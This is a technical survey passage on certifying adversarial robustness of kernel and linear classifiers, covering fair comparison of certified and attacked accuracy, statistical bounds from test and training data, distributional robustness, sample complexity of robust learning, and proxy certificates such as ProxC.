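Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the robust share of a test set only if both describe the same problem. It is tempting to combine figures from different studies. SAVer proved 48% of correctly classified MNIST images robust at a perturbation of 0.08, for example, and Laplacian ridge regression kept 89.6% accuracy on QMNIST under an attack of 20/255, which is also about 0.08. But the difference between these figures measures nothing, because they come from different classifiers and test sets. A fair comparison needs to meet several conditions:

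- **Model.** The certificate and the attack use the same trained coefficients, kernel width and decision rule. For an SVM that combines pairwise votes, an attack succeeds only when the final vote changes.
- **Inputs.** Both use the same test inputs and the same rule for counting misclassified ones.
- **Norm and size.** Both use the same perturbation norm and the same list of sizes. Converting an L2 radius into an L-infinity one can shrink it 28-fold on a 784-pixel image, so the gap would then include the loss from the conversion.
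- **Input range.** Both apply to the same set of legal inputs. If the certificate assumes the pixel limits and the attack breaks them, a successful attack within the certified radius contradicts nothing.

At each perturbation size, the comparison should report certified accuracy, accuracy under attack and the difference between them, which is the share of images that are classified correctly but neither certified nor successfully attacked. An average attack distance is a poor substitute if some attacks fail, because it leaves out the images that were hardest to attack. Han and Rubinstein's averages for gradient descent on Gaussian SVMs count only successful attacks, and with narrow kernels only about a quarter of the images were attacked successfully.

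A study that runs several attacks should count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies gives 70%, but the classifier is correct on only 60 images under both attacks. For kernel classifiers, the attacks should include one that lowers the ratio of scores and one that starts from training inputs of another class, because these still have a direction to follow where the usual gradient fails.

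Some studies of kernel classifiers come close to this standard. Hein and Andriushchenko computed attack distances and certified radii for the same Gaussian classifiers in the same norm. The average attack distance was 33 to 69 times the average certified radius, but averages don't show what share of inputs is undecided at a particular perturbation size. Smith and colleagues also attacked a Gaussian process classifier for which they had computed a bound, but the bound covers every possible input, while the attacks started from particular test images.

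Interval and affine bounds also apply to kernel logistic regression and ridge regression, so a fuller comparison is already possible. At a perturbation of 40/255 (0.157), these bounds would probably leave most images undecided, since SAVer's proofs became rare well below that size. A perturbation of 8/255 would be a better starting point. Attacks of that size left Gaussian logistic regression with 72% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and the bounds would show how much of that accuracy can be proven to hold against every perturbation of the same size.

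## From certified test points to unseen inputs

Each certificate described so far covers only one tested input and the ball around it, except the domain-wide bound for Gaussian processes, which covers every possible input. Predicting how a classifier will perform on new inputs requires statistics as well as proofs.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right with a certificate at some fixed perturbation size. Let p be the certified accuracy over the whole distribution that the test images came from. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Here the chance that the observed share exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of test images. Setting this chance to 5% gives

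t = √(ln 20 / (2n)),

which is 0.039 for 1,000 images. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at least 0.900 − 0.039, or about 86%. With 100 test images and the same 90% share, the limit would be 78%, and with 10,000 it would be 89%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives about 88% for the 1,000 images.

The calculation assumes that the test images are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Ten digits from each of 100 writers are not 1,000 independent images if the new digits will come from new writers. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the classifier, the verifier or the perturbation size. If someone certified 20 classifiers on the same images and kept the best, the 5% should be divided equally among the 20, which lowers the limit to 84.5%. Finally, the verifier must be sound. If each certificate can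 fail with probability 0.1%, as with randomized smoothing, the share of inputs that are robust may be another 0.1 percentage points lower.

The 86% is a prediction of how often decisions will be right under attack, not of how often the verifier will certify the inputs it receives, because an adversary may already have altered them. If the original image has a robust radius of 1.2 and the adversary moves it by 1, the decision is still right, but the new image may have a robust radius of only 0.2. Even a complete verifier is sure to certify a size of 1 after an attack of size 1 only if the original radius is more than 2.

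The estimate is no longer valid if the input distribution shifts. If at most a tenth of the new inputs come from some other source, certified accuracy is still at least 0.9 × 86%, or 77%. Without such a limit, the test set provides no guarantee about the new inputs. An adversary can cause a shift without perturbing anything, since a spammer who can choose the starting message will pick one near the decision boundary. Each certificate still holds, however, because it is a theorem about the scores near one input, wherever that input came from.

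### A bound from the training data

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training inputs, because the classifier was fitted to them. A bound that holds for every function in a family at once avoids this problem, since it also holds for whichever function training selects. Bietti and colleagues prove one for L2 perturbations. Let N be the RKHS norm of a kernel classifier without an offset, and call y·f(x)/N the normalised margin of a labelled input. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, and for every g > 0, the error rate under the worst perturbations of size ε is at most

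(share of training points with normalised margin below g + 2ε) + (a term of order B/(g√n)).

B is the root mean square length of the training inputs in feature space, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The second term also hides logarithmic factors. The proof runs as follows:

1. Fix a limit λ on the RKHS norm. If the feature map never stretches distances, a perturbation of size ε changes the score by at most λε, as in the RKHS-norm certificate. An attack can then succeed only where y·f(x) is below λε, so the question becomes one about unaltered inputs.
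2. Replace the yes-or-no event "y·f(x) is below λε" with a ramp, which equals 1 up to λε and falls to 0 over a further distance γ. Its average over the distribution is at least the error under attack. Its average over the training set is at most the share of training points with y·f(x) below λε + γ.
3. Bound the difference between these two averages for all functions with norm up to λ. The difference depends on how well such functions can fit random labels on the training inputs. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that ability is at most λB/√n, and the slope of the ramp multiplies it by 1/γ.
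4. Repeat the argument for λ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and similarly for γ, giving each case a share of the allowed failure probability. Rounding N up to the next power of two at most doubles it, which is where the 2 in 2ε comes from.

The condition in step 1 holds for a Gaussian kernel with a length scale σ of at least 1, but never for a Laplacian kernel. The same proof works for both if we replace ε with the largest feature-space distance that a perturbation of size ε can cause. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, that distance is 0.1.

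If the norm limit and g = 0.1 are fixed before training, step 4 is unnecessary. A standard version of the bound then limits the error under attack to the share of training points with normalised margin below 0.1 + g = 0.2, plus 2B/(g√n) and a small term for 95% confidence. For this kernel with 60,000 training images and a share of 3%, the error is at most 3% + 8.2% + 1.7%, or about 13%. With 1,000 images and the same share, the bound is 79%, which is useless for a two-class problem.

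The bound is informative only when most training points have normalised margins well above the perturbation and n is large compared with 1/g². Keeping the middle term below 10% requires 40,000 examples for g = 0.1 and a million for g = 0.02. An SVM with scores near 1 and an RKHS norm of 50 has normalised margins near 0.02, so 60,000 images would be too few to meet that 10% limit. The bound is also uninformative, as it should be, for a very narrow kernel that memorises random labels. Every training point then has a normalised margin of 1/√n, and any g small enough to be useful makes the middle term at least 2.

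A held-out test set gives a better guarantee than the margin bound. The RKHS-norm certificate covers every correctly classified test image with a normalised margin above 0.1, without g or the factor of 2. If 3% of 1,000 test images don't meet this condition, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error under attack to about 7%. The margin bound is more useful for explaining why a small norm helps on new data and for deciding how strongly to penalise the norm.

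Bietti and colleagues used it in this second way for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, plotting the distribution of normalised margins for several penalty strengths. The plots suggested that weak penalties work better against small perturbations and strong penalties against large ones, and attacks on test images showed the same pattern. The plots were not certificates, because the researchers divided the margins by a lower bound on each network's RKHS norm.

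PAC-Bayes bounds apply instead to a predictor drawn at random from a trained distribution. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) derives such bounds for loss under attack. These bounds cover linear regression with Gaussian noise, so they don't carry over directly to classification.

### Every distribution within a given distance

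To handle shifts in the data, distributional robustness aims to bound the average loss for every distribution within a distance r of a known one. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement of the inputs that turns one into the other, with labels unchanged.

An upper bound takes one line. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, moving an input by some distance raises its loss by at most L times that distance, so an average movement of r raises the average loss by at most rL. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko and colleagues prove that

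worst average loss + gap = average loss + rL,

where the gap is never negative and is zero if the loss is a convex function of the input. Linear classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss meet this condition, and L is then at most ‖w‖* in the two-class case.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has ‖w‖* = 0.5 and an average hinge loss of 0.12 on the original distribution. On any distribution within distance 0.2, the average hinge loss is at most 0.22. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the error rate is at most 22%. The estimate from certified test points does not account for such a shift.

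The earlier paper by Cranko and colleagues also covers multiclass logistic regression, where it bounds L by the operator norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. With L2 norms throughout, this bound can be too small by a factor of √2. The exact value of L for inputs of class c is the largest ‖w_j − w_c‖* over the other classes j. The same norms appear in the exact multiclass certificate.

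#### An averaged budget and a budget for each input

The guarantee concerns an average, unlike a certificate. Take the two-centre classifier f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²), and suppose every input is at x = 0 with label +1. The decision boundary is at x = 1.5, and the steepest slope is 0.883.

| What the adversary may do | Highest average hinge loss | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Move each input by at most 1 | 0.65 | 0% |
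| Move the inputs by 1 on average | 0.71 | 67% |
| Upper bound, average loss + rL | 0.88 | |

Every robust radius is 1.5, so an adversary with a budget of 1 for each input can't change any decision. If the budget is instead an average of 1 across inputs, the adversary can leave a third of them unchanged and move the rest just over the boundary. As with linear classifiers, a bound for the average budget also holds for per-input budgets, but it doesn't identify any input whose decision is safe.

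Cranko and colleagues prove that the averaged adversary gains nothing from splitting a point and sending the parts to different places, provided that no single point has positive probability. They write that finite training sets also qualify, but the example contradicts this, because moving its one point as a whole gives a loss of 0.65 and splitting it gives 0.71.

The example also has a gap of 0.17 between the worst average loss and the bound, because the loss isn't convex. Cranko and colleagues limit the gap using the loss's convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss. This limit is uninformative for a Gaussian-kernel classifier with unrestricted inputs, because the loss is bounded and its convex envelope is therefore constant. The theorem then only guarantees that the gap is at most rL. Restricting the inputs to legal images can help.

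In a simulation on 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers with random coefficients, the loss under attack was close to the upper bound. Those kernels were as wide as the typical distance between images, which makes the scores nearly linear over small perturbations. The gap between the loss and the bound could be much larger for a trained classifier with a narrower kernel.

Certified test points also give a guarantee when only the average movement of the inputs is bounded, and it doesn't require convexity or a Lipschitz constant. If the inputs move by r on average, at most a fraction r/R of them can move further than R. Each of the others keeps its decision if its certified radius is at least R. With 86% certified accuracy at R = 1.5 and an average movement of 0.1, the error rate is therefore at most 14% + 6.7%, or about 21%.

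#### From the training set to the true distribution

A distributional guarantee centred on the training set covers future inputs only if the true distribution lies within r of the training set. The distance between the two is at least the average distance from a new input to its nearest training input, because each new input must be moved to some training input. For images, this average is usually much larger than the perturbations of interest. It also shrinks slowly as the training set grows. If the data vary in ten independent directions, halving it takes about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times as many examples. The guarantee is more useful when it is centred on the true distribution and the average loss is estimated from held-out inputs.

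### How many training examples robustness needs

Measuring certified accuracy to within four percentage points takes 1,000 test inputs, regardless of dimension. Learning a robust classifier can take many more examples as the dimension grows, even when the classes are far apart. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies distributions for which some linear classifier makes no mistakes under perturbations of size r, measured in any Lp norm with p above 1, including L-infinity. The robust loss is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation of size r.

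For ordinary accuracy, what matters is the aspect ratio ρ, the L2 diameter of the data divided by the L2 distance from the best hyperplane to the nearest data. By a classical result of Vapnik, a linear SVM that tolerates no training errors has an expected error of order ρ²/n after n examples, whatever the dimension d. Robust loss behaves differently. For any r > 0 and any ρ > 20, and for every algorithm that returns a linear classifier, there is a distribution of this kind, with aspect ratio at most ρ, on which

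expected robust loss ≥ c·d/n

for some constant c > 0. (A loss can't exceed 1, so this can hold only when n is at least of order d.)

The proof uses data on d parallel line segments, one for each dimension. Points on the lower part of each segment are negative, points on the upper part are positive, and a gap separates them. Any hyperplane that passes through all the gaps is perfectly accurate, and the gaps are wide enough to make one easy to find. But only one hyperplane is robust at radius r, and it crosses each segment at a particular point in the gap. To find it, the learner has to locate the edges of all d gaps. Each segment gets about n/d of the n examples, so the example closest to an edge is typically about d/n of the segment's length away. An error of that size on every segment produces a robust loss of order d/n.

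With 784 pixels, d/n is 1.3% for 60,000 images and 78% for 1,000, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The theorem proves that a difficult distribution exists, but it does not show that images of digits follow such a distribution. Earlier work by Cullina and colleagues implies that the number of examples never has to grow much faster than d, because robust and ordinary linear classification have the same VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a family of classifiers can produce.

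The difficult distributions leave no slack beyond r. When there is slack, the dependence on d can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace every data point with its ball of radius r and let γᵣ be the L2 distance from these balls to the best hyperplane between them. Dividing the L2 diameter of the enlarged data by γᵣ gives the robust aspect ratio ρᵣ. They prove that an adversarial version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, has an expected robust loss of order ρᵣ²/n. It starts with zero weights and goes through the examples once. For each, it computes the worst perturbation exactly, and if the perturbed input z is on the wrong side, it adds y·z to the weights. The total number of such corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on n, so corrections become rare, and an input that needs no correction is one that the current classifier gets right under attack. (As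 printed, the algorithm has no offset, so data that need one must have a constant feature added.)

Suppose the data have an L2 diameter of 10 and the best hyperplane is 2 away from the nearest point.

| L2 perturbation size r | γᵣ | Robust aspect ratio | Examples needed, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 138 | 762 |

The last column compares upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller. For L-infinity perturbations, the dimension d can also re-enter the bounds through the diameter, since a ball of radius r has an L2 diameter of 2r√d. The distance between the class means limits the average radius of an accurate linear classifier, and more examples can't raise that limit.

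Schmidt et al. and Dan et al. had earlier found that robustness also takes more data when the classes are two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Bhattacharjee et al. attribute that difference to the best possible robust loss being higher than the best possible ordinary loss. In the separated case both losses are zero, so the extra examples are needed only to find the right hyperplane.

The upper bound extends to kernel classifiers, with the robust aspect ratio measured in feature space. But the algorithm must find the worst perturbation of each training input under a nonlinear kernel, which is NP-hard in general for L-infinity perturbations. If it used a gradient attack that missed this perturbation, it would skip a correction, and the theorem would no longer apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave a matching lower bound for kernels to future work.

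### Certificates that hold only on average

The estimate of 86% certified accuracy is already a guarantee on average, so a user who accepts every decision will be wrong under attack at most 14% of the time. A quick test that rejects doubtful inputs could lower that rate without certifying each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose such a test, ProxC, for classifiers whose certificates take a lot of computation. It replaces the certificate with a quick proxy, such as whether the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold. ProxC guarantees that false approvals, where the proxy approves a decision that a perturbation has changed, make up at most a chosen share α of future inputs on average.

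The threshold comes from a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs:

1. Run the expensive certificate on each calibration input. One that it certifies can't lead to a false approval, because no allowed perturbation changes its decision.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every calibration input, and count how many of the uncertified ones the proxy approves at a given threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). This target is stricter than α because an L2 perturbation of size r can raise the probability of approval, and the noise limits by how much.
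4. For each new input, add noise once and evaluate the proxy once.

With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the stricter target is 2.7%, which allows up to 12 approvals of uncertified inputs among 500 calibration inputs. At r = 0.75, the target is 0.08%. No threshold can meet that target with fewer than about 1,200 calibration inputs, because 1 is added to the count. The experiments used 200 to 500, and the standard version has no result at that size.

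On ImageNet at r = 0.14, randomized smoothing certified 70% of decisions using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The proxy approved 56%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3%. The proxy takes one run and choosing the class takes another 50, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39. At r = 0.5, smoothing certified 55% and the proxy approved 29%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy did not approve a decision raised approvals at r = 0.14 to 72%, but reduced the number of runs by a factor of only 2.4.

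The user no longer gets a proof for each input. The 5% limit on false approvals is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, the guarantee allows about one approval in eleven to be false, and if it approves 29%, about one in six. The false approvals may all fall in one rare class. The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can exceed it, and in one experiment it reached 5.8%. The guarantee also requires that inputs, before any perturbation, come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs.

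This last condition matters most against a real adversary. A spammer who finds one message that the proxy often wrongly approves can send it repeatedly, and a guarantee that holds on average over ordinary mail then offers no protection. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

The tests of the method covered only neural networks. Linear classifiers don't need it, because their exact certificates are already quick to compute. For kernel classifiers, SAVer's 0.42 seconds per image is often fast enough, so a proxy is more useful with branch and bound, which can take minutes per input.
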